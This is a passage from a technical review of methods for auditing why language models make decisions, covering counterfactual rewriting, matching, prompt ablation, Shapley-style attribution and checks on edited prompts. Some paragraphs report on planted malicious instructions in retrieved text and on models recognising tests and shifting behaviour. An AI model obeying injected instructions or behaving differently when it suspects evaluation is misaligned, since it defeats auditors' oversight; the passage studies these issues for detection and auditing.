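where ε is the error that the rewrite introduces into the target model's output. In other words, it assumes that these errors cancel out on average. Suppose a rewriter tends to polish the prose whenever it adds experience, and the target model rewards polish. The errors then all push the same way, and experience may appear to matter more than a feature with a larger true effect. The theorem is useful for explaining why averaging over several rewrites helps, but it doesn't show that any actual rewriter gets the order right.

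### What LIBERTy tests

Toker and colleagues generated their reference counterfactuals from the equations behind LIBERTy instead of using human edits. They changed one value, recalculated everything that depends on it using the same random terms, and had GPT-4o write the text again. Both versions used the same invented personal details and narrative outline. For CVs, they derived the outline from real personal statements. GPT-4o ran at a temperature of zero to keep random word choices from adding further differences.

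The benchmark contains interviews with nurses, forum posts about symptoms, and CV statements. The target model predicts workplace violence from the interviews and a disease from the forum posts. The texts average more than 300 words, much longer than a typical CEBaB review.

Besides the error distance, Toker and colleagues report *order-faithfulness*, which measures only whether a method orders effects correctly. Each comparison is about which of two possible changes to the same text, such as a higher degree and a different race, raises the probability of a given label more. The score is the share of comparisons in which the method agrees with the reference. A perfect method scores 1, and guessing would score about 0.5 if ties are rare.

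They first compared four instructions for the rewriter, Gemini-1.5-Pro, using CV statements and three small target models. The table describes the prompts as they appear in the paper.

| Variant | What the prompt adds to the requested change | Error | Ordering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only Change | Keep all other aspects unchanged | 0.59 | 0.49 |
| Fix All | Here are all the features, and some may need adjusting for consistency | 0.54 | 0.58 |
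| Fix Confounders | These confounders must not change | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| Mediators and Confounders | These confounders must not change, and these mediators may need adjusting | 0.57 | 0.54 |

The names Fix All and Only Change are confusing. Toker and colleagues describe Fix All as an instruction to hold every other feature fixed, but its printed prompt allows the other features to change, while the Only Change prompt forbids this. They also call Mediators and Confounders the best variant and use it in all their other experiments, although it came third on both measures.

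If the prompts ran as printed, the variant that prohibited all other changes performed worst. That makes sense for this benchmark, because its references measure total effects, which include changes to other features. Prohibiting those changes is still appropriate for measuring a direct effect. The wording made only a modest difference. On the same statements and target models, the best matching method had an average error of 0.28, about half that of the best instruction.

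### Why the two benchmarks disagree

The full results reverse the ranking from CEBaB. Across three data sets and five target models, rewriting had an average error of 0.55 and an ordering score of 0.49, which is no better than guessing. The best of the matching methods had an average error of 0.34 and an ordering score of 0.74. It embeds texts with a DeBERTa model trained to predict the label, then averages over the three nearest texts.

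| Results for | Rewriting: error | Rewriting: ordering | Matching: error | Matching: ordering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nurse interviews | 0.47 | 0.58 | 0.32 | 0.76 |
| Symptom posts | 0.67 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.75 |
| CV statements | 0.52 | 0.52 | 0.35 | 0.72 |
| DeBERTa as target model | 0.50 | 0.59 | 0.16 | 0.88 |
| GPT-4o as target model | 0.58 | 0.49 | 0.48 | 0.70 |

Toker and colleagues attribute the reversal to how each benchmark obtains its references. For CEBaB, people made small changes to existing reviews, and a language model given the same task does much the same. A good score on CEBaB may therefore show only that the model edits like a person. In LIBERTy, the reference follows from equations that the model has never seen, so the model has to guess what else should change.

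Some evidence supports the first half of this explanation. The best rewriter on CEBaB was T5, a far smaller model than ChatGPT, which had been trained on human edits of the same kind as the references. Gat and colleagues also built a second benchmark from tweets, with reference edits written by GPT-4. On that benchmark, ChatGPT had an average error of 0.39, against 0.59 for the best matcher. Rewriting did better than matching on both benchmarks, and in both the references were made by editing a text.

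The second half fits the results less well. Rewriting did worst on the symptom posts, where changing one feature changes the fewest others. In their equations, sensitivity to light and nasal congestion both influence headache, but the other five symptoms influence nothing else. If rewrites fail because the rewriter doesn't know which other features should change, they should have done best on these posts.

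One especially strange result there is that rewriting agreed with the reference order in only 10% of comparisons when Llama 3.1 was the target model. Random errors would lower agreement only to about half, so something systematic must have gone wrong. The rewrites may have reversed the effects, or the scoring may have counted many ties as disagreements. But this anomaly doesn't explain the overall result, because leaving Llama out of all three data sets raises the average ordering score for rewriting only from 0.49 to 0.54.

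A different objection is that LIBERTy's synthetic texts favour matching. There are three ways in which they might.

GPT-4o wrote both the references and the pool of texts that the matching programs search, while a different model did the rewriting. The references contain changes that the equations don't require. In one example, the only intended change is that an applicant's socioeconomic background goes from low to medium, but the new statement also says that she has "embraced opportunities to lead teams", which the original doesn't mention. If GPT-4o tends to add leadership to the statements of better-off applicants, the matched texts will tend to include it too. A rewriter that changes only the applicant's background will then score lower for leaving it out, even though its edit is cleaner.

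LIBERTy also has no hidden confounders. Toker and colleagues drew the personal details and outlines at random, independently of the features, so any differences in them average out over many matches. In real CVs, the quality of the writing may vary with education, and a matching program that doesn't account for this will attribute part of the effect of writing quality to education.

Finally, the winning matcher resembles some of the target models, because its embedding comes from a DeBERTa model trained to predict the same label. Its advantage over rewriting is much larger when the target is DeBERTa than when it is GPT-4o. For GPT-4o on CV statements, rewriting had the lowest error of all the methods, at 0.43 compared with 0.50 for this matcher, although the matcher did slightly better on ordering. On CEBaB, a similar matcher trained to predict star ratings did no better than picking a random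 review with the new value. A likely reason is that such a model places reviews with the same rating close together, so the nearest review with worse service tends to have the same number of stars, which hides the effect of service.

The objection has some merit, but neither the similarity of the models nor downstream changes can easily explain how much worse rewriting did than matching on the symptom posts. With GPT-4o as the target model, rewriting had an error of 0.79 on these posts, compared with 0.46 for matching. The references themselves seem reasonable, since human readers found every listed symptom in the posts they checked, compared with 84.7% of the listed features in the CV statements. Someone would need to read the failed rewrites to find out what went wrong.

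In a hiring audit, the choice between the two methods depends mainly on what the auditor wants to measure. Rewriting suits a direct effect, such as whether the same applicant would fare worse with fewer years of experience. Matching compares applicants as they occur in the pool, so it also captures whatever tends to accompany a short career, but it needs a large collection of texts with known features. An auditor with such a collection can use both methods, and should read some of the pairs before trusting either if the results differ widely. Neither benchmark tested a current model as the rewriter. A stronger model would probably follow instructions more closely, but it still wouldn't know the causal relationships in the applicant pool unless the auditor supplied them.

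### Models that edit inputs to explain themselves

A model can also edit its own input, making the smallest edit that it predicts will flip its label. It then labels the edited text in a new conversation. The edit is *valid* if the label flips, and *minimal* if no smaller edit would have flipped it. A valid and minimal edit would show what the decision depended on, at least for that text.

*An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* tested ten models from the Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families on film reviews and on judging whether one sentence follows from another. The share of valid edits ranged from 3% for the smallest Llama model to 96.5% for a Llama model with 8 billion parameters. Each doubling in size added about 12 percentage points on average, with much of the gain among the smaller models. With the basic prompt on film reviews, Llama's rate rose from 44% at 3 billion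 parameters to 80% at 8 billion, and only to 82% at 70 billion.

Kalyvas and colleagues, who ran the study, interpret the trend as evidence that larger models are better at identifying what their own decisions depend on. The trend could also arise because larger models are better at editing. Rewriting a hostile review as an enthusiastic one will flip the label given by the model that wrote the edit, but it would flip almost any competent model's label too. Having each model also classify edits written by other models of similar size could help separate the two explanations. If a model has specific information about its own decisions, its own edits should flip its label more often than the other models' edits do.

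Dehghanighobadi, Fischer and Zafar (2025) found in *Can LLMs Explain Themselves Counterfactually?* that models sometimes struggle to produce counterfactual edits, and that when given the edited input, they often don't make the decision the edit was meant to produce. Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025) found in *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* that models asked for a counterfactual usually produced a valid one, but changed far more than necessary. When asked for a minimal edit, they typically changed too little to flip the decision.

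The two goals conflict because a minimal edit has to stop just after the decision flips, and the model may not know where that point is. Suppose a model gives a review a 10% chance of being positive, and replacing each hostile phrase adds 15 points. Two replacements bring it to 40% and three to 55%, so the minimal edit replaces three phrases. Replacing only two leaves the label unchanged, while replacing five to be safe flips it but no longer shows which changes were necessary.

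The prompt can shift this balance. In one variant, Kalyvas and colleagues had the model list the words behind its decision and then change only a minimal set of them. For Qwen's largest model on film reviews, this raised the score for similarity to the original text from 0.78 to 0.89 but lowered the share of valid edits from 94% to 83%. But for the Llama model with 8 billion parameters, the same variant improved both figures. Across the 20 combinations of model and task, it raised the share of valid edits in 11 and lowered it in nine, including all six combinations that involved the three largest Qwen models.

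Even a valid edit is weak evidence about any single feature. In the study's sample prompt, a film that was "dull, predictable, and failed to engage the audience" becomes "engaging, enjoyable, and pleasantly surprising". All three criticisms change at once, so a tester can't tell from the flip which of them mattered. The edit is more useful for suggesting hypotheses, which a tester could check by changing each criticism separately.

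## Deleting or masking parts of the prompt

In *ablation*, the tester deletes part of the prompt or masks it with a placeholder such as an underscore. This avoids the risk that a rewriter will change more than it was asked to. The tester doesn't need a hypothesis either, since a program can split the prompt into units, such as sentences, and test them all. The remaining text may read oddly, but the harder problem is interpreting the results when several units contain the same information.

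### Removing one unit at a time

Suppose a screening model rejects an accountant after reading a file of 100 sentences. *Leave-one-out* removes one sentence, measures the rejection rate, and puts the sentence back before removing the next. A sentence's score is the rate with the full file minus the rate without that sentence. For n units this takes n + 1 measurements, including one of the full prompt. At 30 responses per measurement, this file requires 3,030 responses.

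A tester who can see the model's token probabilities doesn't need to sample. Liu, Kandpal and Raffel (2024), in *AttriBoT*, take the response R that the model gave to question Q with context C, and calculate how much less likely it becomes without unit sᵢ:

score(sᵢ) = log p(R | Q, C) − log p(R | Q, C without sᵢ)

A score of 0.69 means that removing the unit halves the probability of the response. Each measurement now takes a single pass through the model. However, the score depends on the exact wording of R, so a sentence that only affects how the model phrases a rejection can also score highly. Models available only through an API also typically don't provide the probabilities the score requires, as *Context Dependence and Reliability in Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) points out.

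Leave-one-out fails when units overlap. Suppose two sentences in the file each mention that the accountant has lost her licence. The model rejects her 90% of the time when the prompt contains at least one of these sentences, and 10% of the time when it contains neither. Removing one sentence leaves the rate at 90%, so each gets a score of 0, although removing both would lower the rate by 80 points. If the rate were instead 90% only when both sentences were present, removing either would lower it by 80 points, and the two scores would add up to twice the total effect. *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes the redundancy problem in teams of AI agents, where removing an agent changes little if a clone still covers its contribution.

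In *One Fact, Many Places*, Yuan, Yao and colleagues (2026) measured how common such overlap is in long documents with charts and tables. In their main sample, 19.5% of questions depended on a fact that also appeared outside the location marked as its source. For financial reports the figure was 54%, though from only 26 questions. For questions that models had answered correctly, they then masked the marked location. GPT-6.1 Sol still gave the right answer to 94% of the 32 questions whose fact also appeared elsewhere. When they masked every known copy, this fell to 53%. The remaining correct answers may come from missed copies, the model's own knowledge or guessing.

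As Yuan and colleagues explain, masking one copy tests whether the model needs that passage, and masking all of them tests whether it depends on the fact. Neither test shows which copy the model used, so a low score is easy to misread. *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (2026) treats a unit as mainly prior knowledge if its share of the positive leave-one-out scores is below average. Under that rule, both licence sentences would count as prior knowledge, even though the model rarely rejects the applicant without them.

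### Removing random subsets

Removing several units at once can expose this kind of overlap. *ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) keeps or removes each sentence at random with equal probability and calculates how likely the original response is given what remains. It repeats this with different random subsets, converts the probabilities to log-odds, and fits a linear model that predicts the log-odds from which sentences were present. Each sentence's weight in the linear model is its score. The fitting method, LASSO, pushes most weights to zero, which suits prompts where only a few sentences matter. In one example, 32 random subsets were enough for a context of 98 sentences.

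The licence example shows why this helps. The rejection rate is 90% when a given licence sentence is present. When it is absent, the other is still present half the time, so the rate averages 50%. A linear fit to the rejection rates would give each sentence 40 points instead of 0. But the score shrinks quickly with more copies. With five copies, removing one matters only if the other four are also gone, which happens in one subset out of 16, so each gets 5 points. LASSO might then set all five weights to zero.

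Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested two small models on three benchmarks. With 32 subsets, ContextCite matched or beat leave-one-out and several methods based on attention, gradients or text similarity. Liu and colleagues later reported that AttriBoT matched ContextCite with far less computation, but they judged both methods by how well each recovered the units with the highest leave-one-out scores. This test penalizes ContextCite whenever it correctly detects a redundant sentence.

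### Shapley values

The *Shapley value* comes from game theory, where it divides a team's winnings among its members. Imagine adding the units to an empty prompt one by one and recording how much each changes the rejection rate. A unit's Shapley value is its average contribution over all possible orders. If v(S) is the rate when only the units in S are present, the value of unit i is

φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S with i) − v(S)]

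where the sum covers every set S of other units. Whichever licence sentence comes first raises the rate from 10% to 90%, and the other adds nothing. Each comes first in half of the orders, so each has a value of 40 points. Together they account for the full 80. Five copies would get 16 points each, so redundancy dilutes Shapley values more slowly than the weights of a linear fit.

The exact calculation needs a measurement for each of the 2ⁿ subsets, or about a million for 20 units. *Quantifying Retriever-Generator Alignment in RAG with Local Explanations* (2026) therefore describes it as feasible only for small numbers of documents. Sampling some of the subsets gives an estimate, and SHAP is the best-known family of such estimates. In *Does Using Counterfactual Help LLMs Explain Textual Importance in Classification?*, Tan, Cheung and colleagues (2025) say that SHAP needs 100 to 1,000 model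 calls per decision, which they call impractical.

*MaxShapley* (2025) computes Shapley values for the sources a search engine uses to write an answer. A language model splits the answer into key points and scores how well each source supports each point. A set of sources gets credit for its best score on each point, which makes exact Shapley values easy to compute. These values measure how well each source supports the answer, but a source can support an answer that the model would have given without it, so they don't replace an ablation test.

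Even exact Shapley values can't distinguish two sentences that are each sufficient alone from two that have an effect only together. If the model needed both licence sentences to reject the applicant, each would still get 40 points.

### Searching for interactions

The missing information is the *interaction*, the part of a joint effect that the separate effects don't explain. Let A and B each be 1 when its licence sentence is present and 0 when it is absent. If either sentence alone is enough to raise the rejection rate, the rate in percent is 10 + 80A + 80B − 80AB. If both are required, it is 10 + 80AB. The interaction is the coefficient of AB, which is negative when the sentences are redundant and positive when they work only together.

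Kang, Butler and colleagues (2025), in *SPEX*, illustrate interactions with a film review that contains the sentence "Her acting never fails to impress". Methods that score words separately give "never" and "fails" credit for positive sentiment, but don't show that the two words produce it as a pair. Testing every combination quickly becomes impractical as prompts get longer, since a prompt of 100 units has 4,950 pairs and about 75 million groups of five. Earlier methods were limited to around 20 units.

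SPEX handles up to about 1,000 units by assuming that only a few combinations of them matter. It chooses what to mask using an error-correcting code, a method for reconstructing a message from a noisy signal. Each important combination produces a recognisable pattern in the model's outputs across these masks, and the decoder identifies the combination from that pattern. With the settings Kang and colleagues used, this takes about 3,840 × log₂(n) model calls for n units.

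*ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) cut the number of model runs needed to about a tenth for the same accuracy on two tasks. It relies on the observation that when a group of units interacts, smaller groups within it usually do too. Boosted decision trees learn this structure well because they build up combinations one unit at a time. ProxySPEX trains them to predict the model's output from random masks, then extracts the strongest interactions. On average, the method predicted the outputs about 15% to 25% better than a LASSO fit.

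| Method | Measurements for n units | For 100 units |
|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | n + 1 | 101 |
| ContextCite | Chosen by the tester | 32 to 256 in the published tests |
| Exact Shapley values | 2ⁿ | About 10³⁰ |
| SPEX | About 3,840 × log₂(n) | About 25,000 |
| ProxySPEX | 2 to 8 × n × log₂(n) | About 1,300 to 5,300 |

A measurement takes one call if the tester scores a fixed response, but 30 calls if the tester samples 30 responses to estimate a rate.

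These accuracy figures come from prompts with about half of their units masked. A method can predict the model's responses to those prompts well and still be wrong about small changes to the full prompt, which are usually what a tester cares about. The results can also be hard to read. *Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal* (2026) questions whether people can make sense of SPEX's interactions, because the test against human judgement compared them with a flat list of annotated text. In ProxySPEX's notation, for example, the redundant licence sentences get −20 each and −20 for the pair. If the model needed both sentences, only the pair's score would change, to +20.

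### Finding the smallest set that changes the output

The prompt-counterfactual explanations of Goethals and colleagues give a more readable result, a list of the parts whose removal would change the outcome. If the tester wants the rejection rate below 50%, the search returns the two licence sentences as a pair when either one alone would keep the rate at 50% or more, and as two separate explanations when it takes both to do so. Each explanation is minimal, meaning that no smaller part of it would work, but one explanation can be larger than another.

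The search starts by masking each unit separately and scoring the new outputs. If masking a unit brings the score below the threshold, that unit is an explanation. The program then tries combinations of the remaining units, smaller ones first, and skips any that contain an explanation it has already found. With 100 sentences and ten responses per test, checking every pair would take up to 49,500 responses. Goethals and colleagues stop the search after five explanations or 60 seconds.

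To score open-ended text, they pass only the model's output to a separate classifier and combine its verdicts over repeated runs, with these settings:

| Behaviour | Unit masked | Score and threshold | Average size of an explanation for Llama 3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right-leaning news story | Word | Share of 10 outputs, below 5 in 10 | 1.12 words |
| Toxic text | Word | Share of 100 outputs, below 5 in 100 | 1.08 words |
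| Negative story | Sentence | Average negativity of 10 outputs, below 0 | 2.16 sentences |

Some of the explanations look suspicious. Given the headline "RFK Jr. challenges Trump to debate after 'Democrat plant' accusation", the small model OLMo wrote right-leaning stories in eight of ten runs. Masking "challenges" reduced this to one of ten, but so did masking "to". Chance would almost never produce such a large drop, and "to" has no obvious political content, so the underscore that replaced it may have disrupted the headline. A tester could check by inserting an underscore without removing any words.

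The toxicity test has a different problem. Goethals and colleagues ran 1,000 prompts and kept those that most often produced toxic text. Some of these probably scored high partly by luck, so their scores would tend to fall on a second run even if the prompts weren't edited. New responses to the original prompts would give a fairer baseline.

There is better evidence that the words identified in the political explanations influence the model. Goethals and colleagues collected 100 new headlines rich in the 20 words that appeared most often in those explanations. OLMo wrote right-leaning stories for 49.8% of them, compared with 38.3% for random headlines. Replacing the 20 words with synonyms lowered the share to 31.4%. This second comparison is more informative because it keeps the topic roughly constant, while the first could just reflect the headlines' topics.

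### Choosing the units

Smaller units locate an effect more precisely, but there are more of them to test, and removing them is more likely to leave broken sentences. Cheng, Zouhar and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Large Language Model Behaviors through Interactive Counterfactual Generation and Analysis*, add that people reason about phrases and claims rather than isolated words. Their program uses grammar to group words that have to stay together. In "intense pain in the neck", it can remove "intense" alone, but it keeps "in" and "neck" in the same unit.

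For an AI agent, which acts over many steps and uses tools, a natural unit is a turn, such as a user message, a tool's output or a stored memory. In *The Why Behind the Action*, Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026) replay an agent's history one turn at a time and record how much each turn raises the probability of the final action. They then examine the sentences within the most influential turns. In one of their eight constructed cases, a financial assistant told to favour extreme frugality recommended a $1,000 chair. The method traced this to an earlier message in which the user said that buying an expensive laptop had been worthwhile.

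Replaying the history uses only one of the orders that a Shapley value averages over, so the first of two redundant turns gets all the credit. Qian and colleagues' sentence-level score handles redundancy better. It adds the leave-one-out score to a second term, the log-probability of the action given only that sentence minus its log-probability given the full history up to that turn. In the licence example, both terms are 0 for each licence sentence. For an irrelevant sentence, the second term is log(0.1/0.9), or about −2.2, so the licence sentences rank higher. This score needs only about twice as many measurements as leave-one-out.

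If a feature is spread over the text, as a long career is, deleting one mention leaves the others, whatever the unit of deletion. A program that can find all the mentions can delete them together. Yuan and colleagues masked automatically detected copies of facts this way, which closed 78% of the gap between masking one location and masking every known copy. This doesn't work for tone or dialect, because deleting them by position would mean deleting the whole text.

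### Cheaper approximations

AttriBoT speeds up leave-one-out in several ways. It reuses the model's stored calculations for the text before the removed unit, which made leave-one-out about 1.6 times faster in practice. It can also remove whole paragraphs first, then test individual sentences only in the paragraphs that matter. It can also replace the target model with a smaller one from the same family. For a Llama model with 70 billion parameters, the original scores had a correlation of 0.94 with those from an 8-billion-parameter version and 0.88 with those from a 1-billion-parameter version. Together, these methods made the calculation more than 300 times faster.

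Small models are also useful for drawing up a shortlist. The ten units that the 8-billion-parameter model ranked highest included 85% of those with unusually high scores for the large model, so a tester could measure just those ten on the target model. But the shortcuts can still miss redundant information. If the two licence sentences are in different paragraphs, removing either paragraph alone has no effect, and the program may discard both.

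Liaw, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution*, proved that the number of model calls need not grow with the length of the prompt. Their method treats masking as gradual and uses derivatives in random directions to estimate all the leave-one-out scores at once. For a given error ε, it needs on the order of √log(1/ε)/ε calls if the higher-order terms in the model's response to masking shrink quickly. They also proved that no method with the same kind of access can do substantially better. Each call takes more computation than an ordinary one and requires access to the model's internals. Their only experiment used 12 passages and a 1-billion-parameter model, and they note that direct leave-one-out may be faster at that size.

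Asking the model which words mattered takes the least compute. Tan and colleagues did this for reviews, then masked the chosen words and had the model fill the gaps to reverse the sentiment. Replacing three words in short product reviews flipped GPT-4o's classification in 93% of cases. For film reviews averaging 213 words, the classification flipped in only 44% to 46%. Even the 93% figure is weak evidence that the original words drove the decision, because the model wrote the replacements to flip it, and Tan and colleagues don't report a comparison with randomly chosen words.

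### When deletion works better than rewriting

Deletion works best when the prompt consists of separate pieces that could plausibly have been absent. A search system might have returned nine documents instead of ten, so removing one leaves a prompt that could occur in normal use. Rewriting a long document to remove its influence would take far more work, and the tester would have to check every page for side effects.

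Deletion is also good at finding malicious instructions hidden in retrieved text. Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested two types of attack, and ContextCite ranked the planted instruction as the most influential source more than 95% of the time. The same instruction planted in several documents would be harder to catch, because the remaining copies would still influence the model after one was removed. Testers should therefore group documents with overlapping content and remove each group together, especially for material such as financial reports.

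Deleting only a tool's output leaves the agent's request for it without a reply, so it is usually better to delete both. The agent's later messages may also repeat the output. If the tester keeps those messages, the test measures only the output's direct effect. To measure the total effect, the tester has to delete everything after the output as well and let the agent continue from there.

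## Keeping edited prompts close to ordinary input

An edit can change a model's decision even if the model never used the removed feature. The model may instead be reacting to an *off-distribution* prompt, meaning one unlike the inputs it receives in training or use. This probably happened with the headline about RFK Jr., where masking "to" reduced right-leaning stories as much as masking "challenges".

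Each way of editing a prompt can make it unlike ordinary input in a different way. Deletion leaves broken sentences or placeholders that ordinary prompts rarely contain. Inserted text can create improbable combinations. In a loan application from Arcuschin and colleagues, an added sentence described an applicant named Miguel Garcia as Hindu, and Claude Sonnet 4's decision changed. Their automatic filter checks whether an edit changed anything besides the target feature, not whether the result is plausible. It sometimes flagged implausible edits anyway, such as one that produced a "salutatorian" (the student ranked second in the class) with a mediocre 3.1 grade average. Rewriting avoids both problems but leaves the text in the rewriter's own polished style.

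### Early evidence from smaller models

Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018), in *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult*, repeatedly removed the word that mattered least to a model's prediction, as long as the prediction stayed the same. They tested models that answered questions about a passage or an image, or judged whether one sentence follows from another. The inputs shrank to an average of about two words, with little or no loss of confidence. "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?" became "did", and the model's confidence in the right answer rose from 0.78 to 0.91. People scored 32 out of 100 on the shortened questions about passages, compared with 81 on the full questions.

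A model can therefore stay confident on text that no longer makes sense, so a stable decision doesn't show that the remaining words justify it. The stable decision can still show which words the model ignores. One question asked where the Broncos practised for the Super Bowl, and the model kept its answer when "Broncos" was deleted, even though the passage described both teams. Feng and colleagues attribute this to a flaw in the model rather than in the deletion test, which correctly showed that the team's name hardly affected the answer. But importance scores became erratic as more words were deleted. In another question, "advertisement" went from the most important word to the least important after just one other word was removed.

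Unfamiliar input can also make a model's accuracy collapse even when the input keeps most of the information the model needs. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, replaced a random 90% of the pixels in each image with an average colour, and their image classifier's accuracy fell from 76.68% to 0.5%. New classifiers trained from scratch on images altered in the same way reached 63.53%. The remaining pixels still held most of the information, so unfamiliarity could account for about 63 of the 76 points lost.

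But the new classifiers may have learned to use pixels that the original ignored, so retraining measures what information is available rather than what the original model used. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) also reports a persistent "blurriness bias" when researchers use this retraining test to rank explanation methods.

Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, think the usual objection is slightly wrong. For a given trained model, the tester knows that replacing the words caused the output to change. The problem is that people expect an explanation to reflect what the model learned from its data. Suppose a model learns to label single words as positive or negative, and a tester measures each word's importance by replacing it with a mask symbol. The model never saw that symbol while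 learning the task, so its output for the mask depends largely on accidents such as its random starting weights, and every importance score compares the output for a word with this arbitrary output.

Their experiments suggest that this matters in practice. They compared ordinary models with models also trained on masked text, on questions about a document. For both, they used a random search to look for the words whose removal lowered the model's confidence most. Removing those words lowered confidence by an average of 56 points in the ordinary models and 32 points in the models trained on masked text. The two sets of models may have relied on different words, so the gap can't be attributed entirely to the strangeness of the edited text. Still, an auditor would have reported much larger effects for the ordinary models.

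### What is known about current language models

All of these experiments used small models built for one task. Current language models were trained on a lot of fragmentary and badly typed text, so a missing word may affect them less, but there is little direct evidence either way. Researchers have focused more on whether models favour machine-written text and whether they detect that they are being tested.

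Xu, Li and Jiang (2025), in *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, took 2,245 CVs that people wrote before language models were in wide use. They had several models write a new opening summary for each CV from the rest of its text, then asked each model to choose between its own summary and the human one. They measured bias as the rate at which a model chose its own summary minus the rate at which it chose the human one. After they controlled for quality, the bias ranged from 67% to 82%, which means the models picked their own summaries about 84% to 91% of the time.

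Language models seem to favor model-written text more than people do. Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2025), in *AI–AI bias*, gave both groups pairs of descriptions of the same item, one written by a person and one by GPT-4. Language models chose the product with GPT-4's description 89% of the time, and people chose it 36% of the time. The gap was smaller for scientific papers (78% for models, 61% for people) and films (70% and 58%). Only 13 people took part, and the models are now old.

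Both studies had models write new text from scratch, which changes the style more than asking them to alter one feature would. *Moral Mazes in the Era of LLMs* (2026) tested a case closer to the auditor's, in which a language model rewrote a person's draft of a workplace email. Model judges consistently rated the rewritten emails higher than the drafts. When models wrote the emails from scratch, GPT-4o still mostly preferred them to human emails of similar length.

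Other researchers dispute how much of this is favouritism towards a model's *own* writing. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) reproduced four well-known studies and attributed an average of 89.6% of the measured self-preference to judges' uncertainty. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) found no significant self-preference after controlling for the quality of the texts and the severity of the judges. A preference for machine prose in general is a bigger worry for an auditor. In the CV experiment, GPT-4o strongly preferred its own summaries to human ones but had no consistent preference between its own and other models', so using a different model as the rewriter may not help much. Rewriting both versions, as Reber and colleagues do, makes their styles more similar.

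A strange prompt may also look like a test. Vohra and Ravikiran showed models earlier requests and asked what each had been for. When a request had listed four job applications that differed only in the race suggested by the name, the models nearly always identified it as a fairness or bias test. When the applications also differed in quality, only 2% of the models' open-ended answers mentioned such a test. A multiple-choice version raised that to 70%, but the figure was 74% for requests with no demographic contrast, so the options probably suggested the answer.

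A model's recognition that a prompt is a test matters if it changes the decision. In *Value Leakage*, Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) asked models for estimates such as the number of spots on all living giraffes. The user added that a donation would go to a good cause if the estimate was above a threshold, and the counterfactual prompt replaced "above" with "below". Many models shifted their estimates towards the good cause. Most models rarely wrote in their chain of thought that this might be a test, though Kimi and Qwen models did so fairly often. When the prompt began by stating that it was a test, the bias fell sharply in almost all the models they tried and nearly vanished in Claude Opus 4.7.

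Betley and colleagues conclude that hidden awareness of the test probably isn't causing the bias, because telling a model what it already knows should have no effect. That seems right, but a model could already have faintly suspected a test, and that suspicion could have reduced the bias. Effects measured on obviously artificial prompts may therefore be too small. This might partly explain why Karvonen and Marks found large gaps only in realistic hiring prompts, although the details they added also changed the task.

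A model that doesn't mention being tested may still have recognized the test. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that simple classifiers could detect signs of test awareness in the internal activity of all six open-weight models studied, whatever the models wrote. The best classifier for each model had an AUROC above 0.7, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Measurements of test awareness also depend on how researchers build the comparison. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) found that 11.25% of the variance in their results came from which model had written the examples of ordinary use. Using a different model to write them could even change how the tested models ranked.

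### Three checks on an edited prompt

The cheapest check is to measure how *likely* the edited text is under a language model. The usual score is perplexity:

perplexity = exp(−(1/n) Σ log p(tokenᵢ | all earlier tokens))

Lower perplexity means more predictable text. The tester compares each edited prompt with its original and inspects those whose perplexity has risen sharply. This works well for broken grammar, but it can easily miss an improbable combination. Suppose a loan application is 200 tokens long, and the word "Hindu" has a log-probability 5 lower after "Miguel Garcia" than after a typical Indian name. Averaged over the whole text, that difference raises the perplexity by only 2.5%. Scoring only the changed words makes the drop in probability much easier to see.

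A likelihood check also can't detect a style that is too smooth, because machine-written text tends to be predictable. Matching texts on perplexity doesn't remove the preference for such a style either. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) compared outputs within the same perplexity range and still found self-preference in the most predictable quarter. The bias ratio, where 1 means no bias, was 1.48 for coding tasks but only 1.03 for health questions. *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026) tested judges' preferences between languages and found a correlation of only about −0.3 to −0.4 between perplexity and preference. A strict likelihood cut-off would also discard prompts in dialect or imperfect English, so the audit would lose some of the applicants it most needs to cover.

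A *trained classifier* can find differences that perplexity misses. The tester trains it on some of the edited and original prompts, then measures how well it distinguishes edited from original prompts in the rest. Both versions of a CV must go into the same set, either training or test, or the classifier can rely on details it saw in training. An AUROC near 0.5 suggests that the edits leave few detectable traces, while a high value means that the edited prompts differ from the originals in ways the classifier can detect.

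A classifier trained to tell edited prompts from originals may simply detect the intended change. If every original CV mentions a religion and no edited version does, the classifier can score perfectly even when the edits are otherwise natural. A better test compares CVs from which the rewriter removed a religion with CVs that never mentioned one, though the two groups of applicants may differ in other ways. Balancing edits that add the feature with edits that remove it also helps, because the feature's presence then no longer reveals which texts are edited. Even so, the classifier can detect a trace of editing that doesn't affect the target model, or be too weak to detect one that does.

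A *neutral edit* directly tests how the target model responds to editing itself. The tester makes a change that shouldn't matter, such as a paraphrase or a different hobby, using the same method as the real edit and changing about the same amount of text. The real edit's effect has to exceed the neutral edit's effect. Suppose a model invites an applicant in 60% of responses to the original CV, 54% after a rewriter has paraphrased it, and 50% after the rewriter has also removed a religious reference. The rate appears to fall by 10 percentage points, but 6 of those come from rewriting. The corrected effect is the 4-point difference between the two edited versions, because the original rate cancels out when the tester subtracts one effect from the other.

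A paraphrase can shift some decisions one way and others the opposite way, and these shifts can cancel out in an average. A tester who counts the decisions changed by a counterfactual edit therefore also needs to count those changed by the neutral edit.

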